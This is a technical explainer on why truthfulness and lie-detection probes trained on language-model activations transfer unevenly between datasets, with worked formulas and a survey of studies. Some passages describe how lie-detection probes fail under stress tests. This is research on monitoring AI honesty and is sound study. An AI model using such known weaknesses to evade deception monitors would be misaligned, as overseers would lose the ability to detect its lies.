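# Why truthfulness probes transfer unevenly between datasets

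## What truthfulness probes are and how their transfer is measured

A truthfulness probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's activations to predict whether a statement is true, or whether an answer the model has produced is correct. Activations are the numbers the model computes internally while it processes text. Researchers train a probe on one labelled dataset, the source, and often test it on another, the target, without retraining. A good score on the target counts as transfer.

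Probes transfer unevenly between datasets. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found that probes trained on one kind of simple factual statement could often tell true from false statements of other kinds, and took this as evidence that large models represent truth in a general way. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, ran a similar test across ten datasets of questions that models had answered, and concluded that models encode several distinct notions of truth. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, surveyed the literature and found promising, mixed and negative results, with no consensus even within single papers.

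The disagreement matters in practice because a probe used to detect errors or lies will meet inputs unlike its training data. Probes are attractive for this job because they use activations the model has already computed, so they add little computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind uses in public versions of Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes don't detect falsehoods, but the same difficulty arose in developing them, since standard designs trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. Probes for lie detection have done worse. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes on three datasets in which truth is inversely related to a feature that usually accompanies it, such as obedience to instructions.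 Every probe failed on at least one dataset.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes two updates to each vector and adds them to it, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes in detail. One update comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the other comes from a feed-forward network, which uses only the token's own vector. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

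A probe usually uses only one of the many activation vectors a model produces for a sentence. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the open model central to the experiments in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026), has 32 layers, each of which produces a vector of 4,096 numbers for every token. An eight-token sentence yields 256 vectors, or about a million numbers. Poulis and colleagues took the vector at the full stop. In such a model, the vector for a token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last position can reflect the whole sentence.

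When the model writes the text itself, researchers have more choice about which token to probe. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, read the last token of the prompt, before the model had generated any of the answer. Orgad and colleagues got their best results from the tokens that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in a long reply about the capital of Connecticut.

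### Training a linear probe

To train a probe, a researcher runs each labelled example through the model and stores one activation vector, h, together with the label. The language model itself stays as it was. A linear probe has one weight for each number in h. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant offset b:

score = w·h + b

A positive score means "true" or "correct", and a negative score means the opposite. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe consists of 4,096 weights and one offset.

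The usual way to find the weights is logistic regression. It turns the score z into a probability with the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so that a score of 0 becomes 0.5 and a score of 3 becomes about 0.95. It then searches for the weights that fit the labels best. In the version that Azizian and colleagues use, the label y is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and the search minimises

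(1/N) Σ log(1 + e^(−y(w·h + b))) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

over the N training examples. An example that scores 3 on the right side of zero adds about 0.05 to the sum, while one that scores 3 on the wrong side adds about 3.05, so confident mistakes dominate. The last term penalises large weights. Some such brake is necessary, because activation vectors have thousands of numbers and the datasets can be small: one of Marks and Tegmark's holds 354 statements. With fewer examples than dimensions, some set of weights will nearly always separate the labels perfectly, and usually a great many sets will. They can agree on every training example and still disagree on a new dataset.

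The weights w define a direction in activation space, and moving along it raises the score. Researchers call this the truth direction, but it may not represent truth, because w is whatever direction separated the two labels in the source dataset.

A simpler method, which needs no search, sets w to the average activation of the true examples minus the average activation of the false ones. If each activation had only two numbers, and true statements averaged (3, 1) while false ones averaged (1, 1), then w would be (2, 0) and the probe would ignore the second number. Marks and Tegmark call this a mass-mean probe, but it is more commonly called difference of means.

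Marks and Tegmark proposed difference of means because logistic regression can miss the truth direction when another feature overlaps it. Suppose the model represents truth along one direction and the topic of the sentence along a second that partly overlaps the first, and that topic varies within the dataset but is unrelated to the label. Logistic regression will tilt w away from the truth direction to cancel the interference from topic, which helps on the source dataset but may not help on others. The difference of means does not tilt, because topic averages out. For tests on the source itself, Marks and Tegmark added a correction based on how the activations vary, and they dropped it for tests on other datasets. The two methods transferred about equally well in the larger models they studied, but difference of means did worse in the smallest, which had 7 billion parameters. Both remain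 in use. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, compared them with a third linear method and chose logistic regression.

### Statement truth and answer correctness

In this literature, "truthfulness" covers two different labels: statement truth, which applies to a sentence given to the model, and answer correctness, which applies to something the model produces. "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", an example from Marks and Tegmark, is a false statement whichever model processes it. To label answer correctness, Orgad and colleagues ask a model for the capital of Connecticut, compare its free-form reply with the reference answer "Hartford", and label the reply 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Marks and Tegmark deliberately left answer correctness out of their study. On their definition, a question about where Paris is, followed by the word "France",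 has no truth value.

Researchers who write their own statements can make half of them true, keep the sentences short and stick to well-known facts. They can't set correctness labels for a model's answers in this way, because those labels depend on the model. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that Kazei tested on 784 questions, answered 235 correctly; a stronger model would have turned some of the negative examples into positive ones. A correctness label therefore tends to reflect the difficulty of the question and the model's confidence in its answer, and a probe can pick up either. Researchers also have to decide how to handle refusals. Orgad and colleagues discard them, while Kazei's correctness label counts them as wrong answers.

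For these reasons, a finding about statement truth may not hold for answer correctness, or vice versa. Lie detection uses yet another label. Von Klinski and colleagues count an output as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says in its default role as a helpful assistant, even when the model has been told to play a flat-earther.

### Scoring a probe

Accuracy, the share of examples that a probe labels correctly, is easy to misread when one label is more common than the other. Qwen answered 70% of Kazei's questions incorrectly, so a probe that labeled every answer as incorrect would have been 70% accurate without being able to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

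Most studies of transfer therefore report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic* (1982) explained, for medical diagnosis, that this is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a probe gives two true statements scores of 5 and 3, and two false statements scores of 4 and 1. The true statement scores higher in three of the four possible true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5, regardless of how many examples of each label there are.

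AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every score on a new dataset were ten points higher, the AUROC would stay the same, but the probe might classify every item as true with the old cut-off. A high AUROC on a new dataset therefore means the ranking transferred, but the cut-off between "true" and "false" may still need resetting.

An AUROC below 0.5 means that the ranking is reversed because the probe has found something related to the label but with the wrong sign. Ying and colleagues built a dataset in which the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, and they labeled true statements as lies because those defy what the user expects. A probe trained on this dataset and tested on ordinary statements scored about 0.28. Early-layer probes can score close to 0 when the target dataset consists of negated sentences. Reversing the ranking of the 0.28 probe would give 0.72,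 but a user can know to do that only after seeing labels from the target dataset, which a deployed detector doesn't have. Reversals are not visible in some published tables. Orgad and colleagues report the larger of the AUROC and one minus the AUROC, so 0.28 would appear in their table as 0.72.

### Reading a transfer matrix

A transfer matrix collects the scores for every pair of source and target. The one below uses invented AUROC values for three datasets.

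| Trained on | Tested on A | Tested on B | Tested on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| C | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.92 |

Each row here is a source dataset and each column is a target dataset. Azizian and colleagues put targets in the rows and sources in the columns, so it helps to check the layout before comparing tables from different papers. The diagonal scores (0.90, 0.88 and 0.92) are for probes tested on held-out examples from the dataset they were trained on.

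The cells for A and B show directional asymmetry. The probe trained on A scores 0.84 on B, but the probe trained on B scores only 0.62 on A. Such cases appear in the table as a difference between a cell and its mirror image across the diagonal. The top row shows uneven transfer, because the probe trained on A does well on B but scores 0.55 on C, which is close to guessing. Either can occur without the other. If the score from B to A were also 0.84 and the score from C to A were also 0.55, A's transfer would be just as uneven, but neither pair would be asymmetric. Orgad and colleagues observed asymmetric transfer between TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and a set of maths problems, but did not explain it.

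Raw scores mean little until they are compared with the diagonal. The probe from A scores only 0.04 lower on B than B's own probe, whereas the probe from B scores 0.28 lower on A than A's own probe. If B's own probe had scored only 0.70, a score of 0.68 on B from another dataset's probe would have been nearly complete transfer. Mirror-image cells also differ in both the probe and the test examples, so a gap between them may come from the direction each probe learned or from how hard each test set is to classify. The matrix alone does not separate these two causes.

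A transfer matrix describes only one model, and results can differ between models. Kazei tested how well correctness probes transferred between three question sets in several small models. In Llama 3.2 3B, the probes kept about 81% of their lead over always guessing the more common label. In Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B, transfer collapsed.

### Four candidate explanations

The literature offers four main accounts of why transfer succeeds in some cells and fails in others.

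- Models have a general truth feature, as Marks and Tegmark argued for large models, and a probe transfers to the extent that its training data lead it to that feature.
- Probes learn shortcuts, features of wording or dataset construction that happen to predict the label in the source, which is why Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, wants every probe score set beside the score of a classifier that sees only the text.
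- Probes read a shared signal of confidence or recall, so that, in an example from Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, a model's strong association between Barack Obama and Chicago looks much the same inside the model whether it yields the true claim that Obama studied there or the false one that Obama was born there.
- Datasets differ in difficulty, and Poulis and colleagues find that probes transfer less well as the number of steps needed to check a statement grows.

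These accounts can all be partly right about the same probe. Training produces a single w, and anything that helps separate the labels in the source dataset can contribute to it. Ying and colleagues suggest that a probe may mix general and narrow truth directions, and shortcuts or confidence can also be part of the mixture. They also warn that a failed transfer doesn't prove that no general direction exists, because the probe may not have learned it from the training data.

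## What the transfer matrices for model answers show

Two published matrices measure how well probes for the correctness of model answers transfer across a wide range of tasks, one with ten datasets and the other with seven. In both, probes transfer best between datasets that make similar demands on the model. Neither study explains why transfer between two datasets can work better in one direction than in the other. Two other studies show this asymmetry more clearly, but their probes predict something other than whether a whole answer is correct.

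### Ten datasets and four models

Orgad and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, used four models: the original and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B. Their ten datasets cover a wide range of tasks. TriviaQA, HotpotQA and a set of questions about film roles require the model to remember facts. Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, and a second version of HotpotQA each supply a passage to read. Winobias and Winogrande test whether the model can work out what a word such as "she" or "it" refers to. In MNLI, the model must decide whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or leaves it open. In IMDB, it must decide whether a film review is favourable. Math consists of maths problems.

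Each dataset had its own probe, trained on the tokens that state the answer. The probes worked well on their own datasets. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the AUROC was 0.85 on TriviaQA and 0.92 on Math.

One experiment suggests that the TriviaQA probe detects more than the model's preference among possible answers. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. Overall accuracy rose only slightly, but it rose much more on questions where the model showed no preference for the right answer, including some where it nearly always gave the same wrong answer and only rarely the right one. Choosing the most frequent answer would fail on those questions, so the probe's choices must have depended on something besides frequency.

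The probes performed worse on other datasets. Most scores in the matrix are above 0.5, which is weak evidence of transfer because the scoring rule doesn't allow scores below 0.5. A more useful test is whether a transferred probe does better than a method that needs no probe.

### Comparison with the model's own probabilities

A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and computes the token probabilities from these scores. A logit-based error detector might take the average or lowest logit among the answer's tokens and treat a low result as a sign of error. This detector needs no training data, so it has no learned parameters to transfer between datasets.

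For each target dataset, Orgad and colleagues subtracted the score of a logit-based detector from the score of every probe tested there. On most datasets, probes trained on other datasets did not meaningfully outperform this detector. Much of the transfer in the raw matrix could therefore come from information already available in the model's output.

When probes beat the logits, the source and target datasets tended to require the same skill. One such group was TriviaQA, HotpotQA and the film questions, which require factual recall, and another was Winobias, Winogrande and MNLI, which require common-sense reasoning. Orgad and colleagues inferred from these groups that the distinct notions of truth are tied to skills.

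Logits are a demanding baseline for truthfulness probes. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) used the average log-probability of the answer tokens to predict whether Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, had answered a TriviaQA question correctly. The AUROC was 0.76. A probe trained on another dataset that scored 0.70 on the same answers would be well above chance, but it would predict correctness less well than the log-probabilities the model already produces.

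Subtracting one score from the other doesn't show whether the two methods use the same information. A probe and a logit-based detector could both score 0.75 while flagging different errors, and a detector that combined them would then beat either one. To test whether the probe adds information, a researcher would have to fit the two together and see whether the result beats the logit-based detector alone.

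Subtracting the baseline can also create or remove an asymmetry, because the baseline depends on the target dataset. Suppose probes score 0.75 in both directions between datasets A and B, and the logits-only baseline scores 0.75 on A and 0.60 on B. After subtraction, the probe trained on B has no advantage on A, but the probe trained on A has an advantage of 0.15 on B.

### The asymmetry between TriviaQA and Math

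Even with perfect transfer, some asymmetry would be expected between TriviaQA and Math, the pair that Orgad and colleagues left unexplained. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, a probe trained and tested on Math scores 0.92, and one trained and tested on TriviaQA scores 0.85. If the transferred probes matched these scores, transfer from TriviaQA to Math would score 0.92 and transfer from Math to TriviaQA would score 0.85. That gap of 0.07 would reflect only the difference in how easy it is to separate right from wrong answers in each dataset.

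A larger gap, or one in the other direction, would need a cause other than similarity of skill. Trivia questions and maths problems, for example, are equally similar in the skill they require whichever dataset the probe is trained on. Grouping datasets by skill can therefore explain why both cells for a pair are high or both are low, but not why they differ.

The skill account might be extended to explain why transfer is better in one direction than the other. A maths problem may require the model to recall a formula as well as calculate, whereas a trivia question requires no calculation. The maths dataset's demands would then include those of the trivia dataset, but not the reverse. Even so, it isn't obvious which probe should transfer better. The Math probe might have picked up signs of failed recall along with signs of failed calculation, which would help it on TriviaQA. Or it might have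 relied almost entirely on signs of failed calculation, because most maths errors are of that kind, and the TriviaQA probe would then transfer better. Researchers could test this by sorting the maths errors into failures of recall and failures of calculation, and scoring the TriviaQA probe on each kind.

### Seven datasets, with biology and maths apart

Azizian and colleagues built their matrix from seven datasets. Natural Questions and SimpleQA contain general-knowledge questions, while TriviaQA and SQuAD contain questions on general topics with a passage to read. BioASQ covers biology, SVAMP covers simple arithmetic, and GSM8K covers harder maths word problems. A second language model judged whether each answer was right. The main results come from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, with the probe on the last layer at the token that ends the answer. Results for Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were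 similar.

Most probes did much worse on datasets they weren't trained on. The exceptions were probes trained on TriviaQA, Natural Questions or SimpleQA, which transferred well to the other two datasets. BioASQ and the two maths sets fell outside this group. *No Answer Needed* similarly reports that a probe for answer correctness works across several knowledge datasets but doesn't transfer well to arithmetic.

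This may fit the grouping by skill less well than it first appears, because the name TriviaQA covers two different tasks. Orgad and colleagues show the model only the question, so it has to remember the answer. Azizian and colleagues also show it a passage, so it may be able to find the answer by reading. They call their three well-connected datasets, including TriviaQA, "factual recall" tasks, but this version of TriviaQA would be an odd member of a group based on recall. It seems closer to SQuAD, which also comes with passages on general topics, yet they don't name SQuAD as part of the group.

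The passage may matter less than it seems to, because answers to trivia questions are short and often well known, and a model may remember many of them with or without a passage. The probes may also respond more to the style of question, or to how familiar its subject is, than to how the model finds the answer. Testing TriviaQA with and without passages in the same matrix would help separate these possibilities. If transfer depends on the model recalling answers, removing the passages should improve transfer to and from SimpleQA.

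Azizian and colleagues suggest that transfer fails because the model represents different tasks in different regions of activation space. They plotted the activations in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar points close together. The general-knowledge datasets mixed slightly, while biology and maths formed separate clusters. Activations differed much less between right and wrong answers than between tasks.

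Separate clusters can't fully explain the uneven transfer. If the activations for maths answers were those for trivia answers with the same large vector added to each, the plot would show two distant clusters. But a linear probe's score would change by the same amount for every maths answer, so the AUROC would stay the same. For the ranking to fail, the difference between right and wrong answers must point in another direction in the new task, or the probe must depend on some feature that varies within that task for unrelated reasons. Azizian and colleagues report that transfer was better between probes whose weights pointed in similar directions, which is more direct evidence than the clusters.

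### Large asymmetry between MNLI and TriviaQA

Kumaran and colleagues measured transfer between MNLI and TriviaQA in both directions. Gemma 3 27B first answered a question and stated its confidence. The researchers then showed it the question and its answer again and asked it to reply Y or N to whether the answer was correct. Finally, it gave a second answer. The probes used the layer 30 (of 62) activation at the line break just after the displayed answer. At that point, the model had processed the question and the answer but not the request to check the answer.

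The main probes predict the model's verdict, Y or N, rather than whether the answer is correct, and the verdict is often wrong. On TriviaQA, Gemma endorsed 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. On the MNLI trials in the analysis, it endorsed 55% of its right answers and 34% of its wrong ones. A probe that predicted these verdicts perfectly would still be a poor error detector, especially on MNLI.

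The comparison uses about 7,200 TriviaQA questions and 3,395 MNLI trials. Kumaran and colleagues kept only the "neutral" MNLI trials, because Gemma nearly always endorsed and kept its answer on the others. The table gives the AUROC for probes that predict the verdict and for probes that predict whether the second answer will be correct.

| Label and trials | MNLI to TriviaQA | TriviaQA's own probe | TriviaQA to MNLI | MNLI's own probe |
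|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict, all trials | 0.934 | 0.986 | 0.587 | 0.868 |
| Verdict, first answer wrong | 0.897 | 0.958 | 0.573 | 0.813 |
| Second answer correct, first answer wrong | 0.719 | 0.752 | 0.627 | 0.811 |
| Second answer correct, answer changed | 0.474 | 0.617 | 0.602 | 0.857 |
| Second answer correct, first answer wrong and changed | 0.477 | 0.621 | 0.547 | 0.862 |

For the verdict on all trials, the probe from MNLI scores only 0.052 less on TriviaQA than TriviaQA's own probe, while the probe from TriviaQA scores 0.281 less on MNLI than MNLI's own probe. Each loss is measured against the best available probe for the same target, so the fact that verdicts on TriviaQA are easier to predict can't explain the asymmetry. The angle between the two probes' weights can't explain it either, because it is the same in both directions.

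Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the MNLI probe learned a general signal of evaluation that is also present on TriviaQA, while the TriviaQA probe learned something too specific to its own task. Some of their other measurements suggest a possible reason. The strength of Gemma's verdict correlates with its earlier stated confidence at 0.60 on TriviaQA but only 0.09 on MNLI. A probe trained on TriviaQA can therefore predict verdicts partly from features that accompany stated confidence, which would be of little use on MNLI. A probe trained on MNLI has to use features more closely tied to the verdict itself, and these may work on both datasets. The correlations fit this explanation but don't prove it.

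The mix of labels may also have affected transfer. Gemma's endorsement rates imply that it answered N on about 9% of the TriviaQA trials and 54% of the MNLI trials. The MNLI probe therefore had nearly three times as many N examples to learn from, even though its dataset was less than half the size. The TriviaQA probe still scored 0.986 on its own dataset, but many directions fit that dataset, and the shortage of N examples could have made the choice among them less reliable. Retraining both probes on equal numbers of Y and N verdicts would show how much this matters.

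The high score from MNLI to TriviaQA is unlikely to be an accident of the method. As a control, Kumaran and colleagues repeated the transfer test with activations from the third token of the question, and all the scores fell between 0.45 and 0.53. Whatever transfers therefore appears after that point, by the time the model has processed the answer.

When the first answer was wrong, the probes for whether the second answer will be correct show a weaker version of the same asymmetry, scoring 0.719 from MNLI to TriviaQA and 0.627 in the other direction. But in many of these trials Gemma kept its wrong answer, so its second answer was also wrong. A probe can therefore do fairly well by predicting whether the model will change its answer, which depends heavily on the verdict. Among wrong answers on TriviaQA, Gemma changed 97% of those it had rejected and 27% of those it had endorsed. The probes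 in this row may be transferring little more than the verdict signal.

Restricting the test to wrong answers that Gemma went on to change removes that route, and transfer drops to 0.477 from MNLI to TriviaQA and 0.547 in the other direction. Neither score is clearly different from chance, since random variation would typically move the score of a probe with no information by about 0.02 on the 856 TriviaQA trials and 0.04 on the 663 MNLI trials. The reversed order of the two scores therefore means little. Each dataset's own probe does better, at 0.621 on TriviaQA and 0.862 on MNLI. On MNLI at least, the activations contain a good deal of information about which errors the model can fix, but a probe trained on TriviaQA doesn't detect it.

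The same pair of datasets can therefore show strong one-way transfer for one label and almost no transfer for another, with the same model, layer and token. MNLI and TriviaQA also appear in Orgad and colleagues' matrix, but the label there is answer correctness, so the 0.934 can't be used to predict the values in that matrix.

### Long and short answers

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, found an asymmetry between answers of different lengths. They looked for invented details, such as a name, date or citation that doesn't exist or doesn't belong, in answers several paragraphs long. Such an answer can mix true and false details, so a single label for the whole answer would be of little use. Instead, their probes score each token, and a detail's score is the highest among its tokens.

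Obeso and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet label the details in each answer by searching the web to check them. These labels contain errors. A human checker agreed with 84% of a sample of 50, and when the researchers planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the procedure caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unaltered details. For short answers, they used TriviaQA and labelled only the words that answer the question.

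Probes trained on long answers transferred well to short ones, but probes trained on short answers scored lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers did. Label errors can't easily explain this gap, because they would lower the measured scores of both kinds of probe on long answers.

A more likely reason is that long answers contain most of what a probe needs to learn for short ones, and more. In a long answer, the probe has to assess details in the middle of a paragraph, after other claims that may be false, and give low scores to the many tokens that aren't part of any detail. A short answer has only one detail, right after the question. Each long answer also has more labelled details, so a fair comparison between the two kinds of training would have to match the number of details as well as the number of answers.

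Obeso and colleagues also tested their probes on MATH, a set of maths problems. The probes detected wrong answers effectively, although their training labels covered only invented details. This result is hard to reconcile with Azizian and colleagues' matrix, in which maths was isolated from the other datasets. The difference may be due to the training data, since Obeso and colleagues trained their main probes on long and short answers across many subjects, while each probe in the matrix was trained on one dataset. Obeso and colleagues' models also included the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. They tested transfer only from factual details to maths, so it remains unclear whether a probe trained on maths answers would detect invented names and dates.

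## Why two datasets can transfer unequally even when they share a truth feature

Even if a model represents truth along the same direction in datasets A and B, a probe trained on A can do well on B while a probe trained on B nearly fails on A. This can happen when each probe is the best possible one for its own training set, because a probe's AUROC depends on both its weights and how the model's activations vary in the dataset it is tested on.

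### Ordinary cosine similarity

Researchers often compare two probes by the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors:

cos(w_A, w_B) = w_A·w_B / (‖w_A‖ ‖w_B‖)

Here ‖w‖ is the length of w. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Swapping A and B doesn't change the cosine, so it can't explain why transfer works better in one direction than the other.

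The cosine does help explain which pairs of datasets transfer well. For each source and target, Azizian and colleagues compared the cosine with the difference in AUROC between the transferred probe and the target's own probe. The correlation was 0.59 (R² = 0.35), so the cosine accounts for about 35% of the variation in that difference. Seven datasets give 42 combinations of source and target but only 21 cosines, because each pair has the same cosine in both directions of transfer. Any difference between the two directions is therefore part of the 65% that the cosine doesn't explain.

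Azizian and colleagues probably overstate how different their probes are when they describe most of them as nearly orthogonal because the cosines were below 0.5. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, whereas two random directions in the 3,584-dimensional activation space of their main model nearly always have a cosine between −0.05 and 0.05.

Probes for the same concept can also have low cosines. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) trained ten probes to detect toxic comments, each on a different set of 500 examples from one dataset. The average cosine between them was only 0.25. A similar value for two truthfulness probes might be due almost entirely to a shortage of training examples.

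The same doubt applies to an analysis of sparse probes. Azizian and colleagues replaced the penalty on squared weights with one on absolute weights, which sets many weights to zero. The probes worked as well as before, but those trained on different datasets used mostly different dimensions. The overlap was below 15% for most dataset pairs and above 30% for pairs that transferred well, such as TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

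If many dimensions carry the same information, two sparse probes can use different ones. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, trained sparse probes to detect hallucinated answers. Only 4 of the 20 most important dimensions stayed the same when they trained on different portions of the same data. Even 100 dimensions chosen at random gave an AUROC of 0.84. Little overlap between the dimensions that probes use on two datasets is therefore weak evidence that the model represents truth differently in each.

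### Transfer between Gaussian classes

A simple model shows where the asymmetry can come from. Suppose the activations for the target dataset's true examples form a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud, and those for its false examples form another with the same covariance matrix Σ. This matrix describes how much the activations vary within a cloud along each dimension and which dimensions vary together. Let δ be the vector from the centre of the false cloud to the centre of the true one.

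Now take a probe with weights w, trained on any source, and draw one true and one false example from the target. The difference between their scores has an average of w·δ. Each example's score has a variance of wᵀΣw, so the difference has a variance of 2wᵀΣw. The offset b cancels out. Because the difference is also Gaussian, the chance that the true example scores higher is

AUROC = Φ( w·δ / √(2wᵀΣw) )

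where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For example, Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(1) is about 0.84. The numerator is the signal that the probe picks up on the target, and the denominator is the noise. Only w comes from the source.

The best linear probe for the target has weights w* = Σ⁻¹δ (Fisher, 1936). These weights favour dimensions with a lot of signal and little noise, so they usually don't point along δ. Across three models and three datasets, Lee and colleagues got an average AUROC of 0.83 from a probe along δ and 0.95 from logistic regression. Because the two directions can differ, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) used class averages instead of probe weights to look for directions that steer a model towards the right answer.

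With w*, the formula gives an AUROC of Φ(d/√2), where

d = √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

This number is the target's separability, the distance between the two clouds relative to their spread. For a probe from another dataset, substituting δ = Σw* into the formula gives

AUROC = Φ(d·c/√2), with c = wᵀΣw* / (√(wᵀΣw) √(w*ᵀΣw*))

The quantity c is the cosine between the source's probe and the target's own probe, measured with the target's covariance Σ. This weights each direction by how much the target's activations vary along it, so directions with almost no variance barely affect c. Swapping source and target replaces d and Σ with the other dataset's separability and covariance, so both d and c can change.

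### A worked example

Suppose each activation has only two numbers. The first is a truth feature that works identically in datasets A and B. The second is a cue that helps separate true from false in B but is only noise in A. For example, it might track answer length, if correct answers tend to be shorter in B, while length in A varies widely and is unrelated to correctness.

| | Dataset A | Dataset B |
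|---|---|---|
| Difference between class means, δ | (2, 0) | (2, 4) |
| Variance of each number within a class | 1 and 25 | 1 and 1 |
| Best probe, w | (2, 0) | (2, 4) |
| Separability, d | 2 | 4.47 |
| AUROC of the dataset's own probe | 0.92 | 0.999 |

The ordinary cosine between the probes is 4/(2 × 4.47), or 0.45, in both directions.

When the probe from A is applied to B, the signal is 2 × 2 + 0 × 4 = 4. The probe gives the cue zero weight, so the variance of the score is only 2² × 1 = 4. The AUROC is Φ(4/√8), or 0.92. The probe doesn't use the cue, which would help on B, but it still uses the truth feature.

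When the probe from B is tested on A, the signal is again 4, because the truth feature contributes 2 × 2 and the cue contributes nothing. But the probe gives the cue a weight of 4, and the cue's variance in A is 25. The variance of the score is therefore 2² × 1 + 4² × 25 = 404, and the AUROC falls to Φ(4/√808), or 0.56. The truth feature is present in A and the probe from B uses it, but the cue adds much more noise than the truth feature adds signal.

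In the second formula, c is 0.45 from A to B and 0.10 from B to A, while d is 4.47 when B is the target and 2 when A is. The smaller c and the smaller d both lower the score from B to A. That score would have been 0.74 if only c had stayed at 0.45, and 0.62 if only d had stayed at 4.47.

Relying on an irrelevant cue hurts transfer only if the cue varies in the target dataset, so reducing the cue's variance in A alone can almost remove the asymmetry. If that variance were 1 instead of 25, the probe from B would score 0.74 on A. If it were 0.01, the probe would score 0.92, the same as the probe from A scores on B. Neither change would affect the two probes, their ordinary cosine or the AUROC of A's own probe on A.

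Training the probes by difference of means wouldn't help here, since it gives the same two directions. The signal for such probes is δ_A·δ_B whether they transfer from A to B or from B to A. Under the Gaussian model, any asymmetry must therefore come from noise, and one score can't be above 0.5 while the other is below it. If the two mean differences are at right angles, as Lee and colleagues found for their datasets, both scores should be about 0.5. Logistic regression can produce a signal in one transfer direction and none in the other, because it reweights the dimensions according to the source dataset's covariance.

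### Separability and low columns

Because d is a property of the target dataset, it affects every score in that target's column of the transfer matrix. A target with low separability will have low scores from all sources, even those whose probes closely match its own.

Mehrafarin and Konstas found something like this in a matrix of 25 reasoning tasks. They trained probes on activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning to predict whether copying an activation into a run without such reasoning would make the model answer correctly. In Qwen 2.5 7B, transfer to tasks about causes and common sense averaged only 0.52 to 0.57, even from other tasks of the same type. For one of these tasks, Causal Judgement, even its own probe scored only 0.52, so there was almost no signal for a transferred probe to detect, at least along any single direction.

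Subtracting the transferred score from the target's own score removes only part of this effect, because the same c can produce very different losses when own-dataset scores are near 1 or near 0.5. The losses are similar for the scores Orgad and colleagues report, which are 0.85 on TriviaQA and 0.92 on Math. If c were 0.5 in both directions, the Gaussian formula would give 0.76 from TriviaQA to Math and 0.70 from Math to TriviaQA, a loss of 0.16 on Math and 0.15 on TriviaQA.

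A better correction is to convert both scores with the inverse of Φ and divide:

c = Φ⁻¹(transferred AUROC) / Φ⁻¹(own AUROC)

For the verdict probes that Kumaran and colleagues trained on MNLI and TriviaQA, the estimate is about 0.69 from MNLI to TriviaQA and 0.20 in the other direction, so a large asymmetry remains after the correction. The estimate becomes unreliable when the target's own AUROC is close to 1, because small errors in that AUROC then change Φ⁻¹ sharply. It also assumes that the target's own probe is close to optimal.

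Neuroscientists encounter the same problem when they train a classifier on brain scans from one condition and test it on scans from another. In *Generalization asymmetry in multivariate cross-classification*, Van den Hurk and Op de Beeck (2019) simulated pairs of brain-scan datasets, each with 32 scans of 900 points, that had an identical underlying pattern but different amounts of noise. Classifiers transferred better from the noisy dataset to the clean one than in the other direction, by more than 10% when the difference in noise was large. The asymmetry disappeared when the noise was equal.

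A noisy source gives a less accurate direction, but a clean target has a high d and so tolerates errors in direction. Van den Hurk and Op de Beeck recommend reporting transfer scores both ways and using the higher one to judge whether two conditions share a representation. That rule would give the right answer in the worked example, where the score of 0.92 from A to B reflects a truth feature that would be easy to miss from the score of 0.56 from B to A. But a high score could also come from a shared feature other than truth.

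### Mahalanobis cosine similarity

Ying and colleagues proposed a cosine that takes the target's covariance into account, called the Mahalanobis cosine similarity. It has the same form as c:

w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) √(w_BᵀΣw_B))

Their version differs from c in Σ, which is the covariance of all the target's examples, true and false together, so it includes the distance between the two classes as well as the variation within each. In the worked example, their version is 0.77 from A to B and 0.14 from B to A, while c is 0.45 and 0.10.

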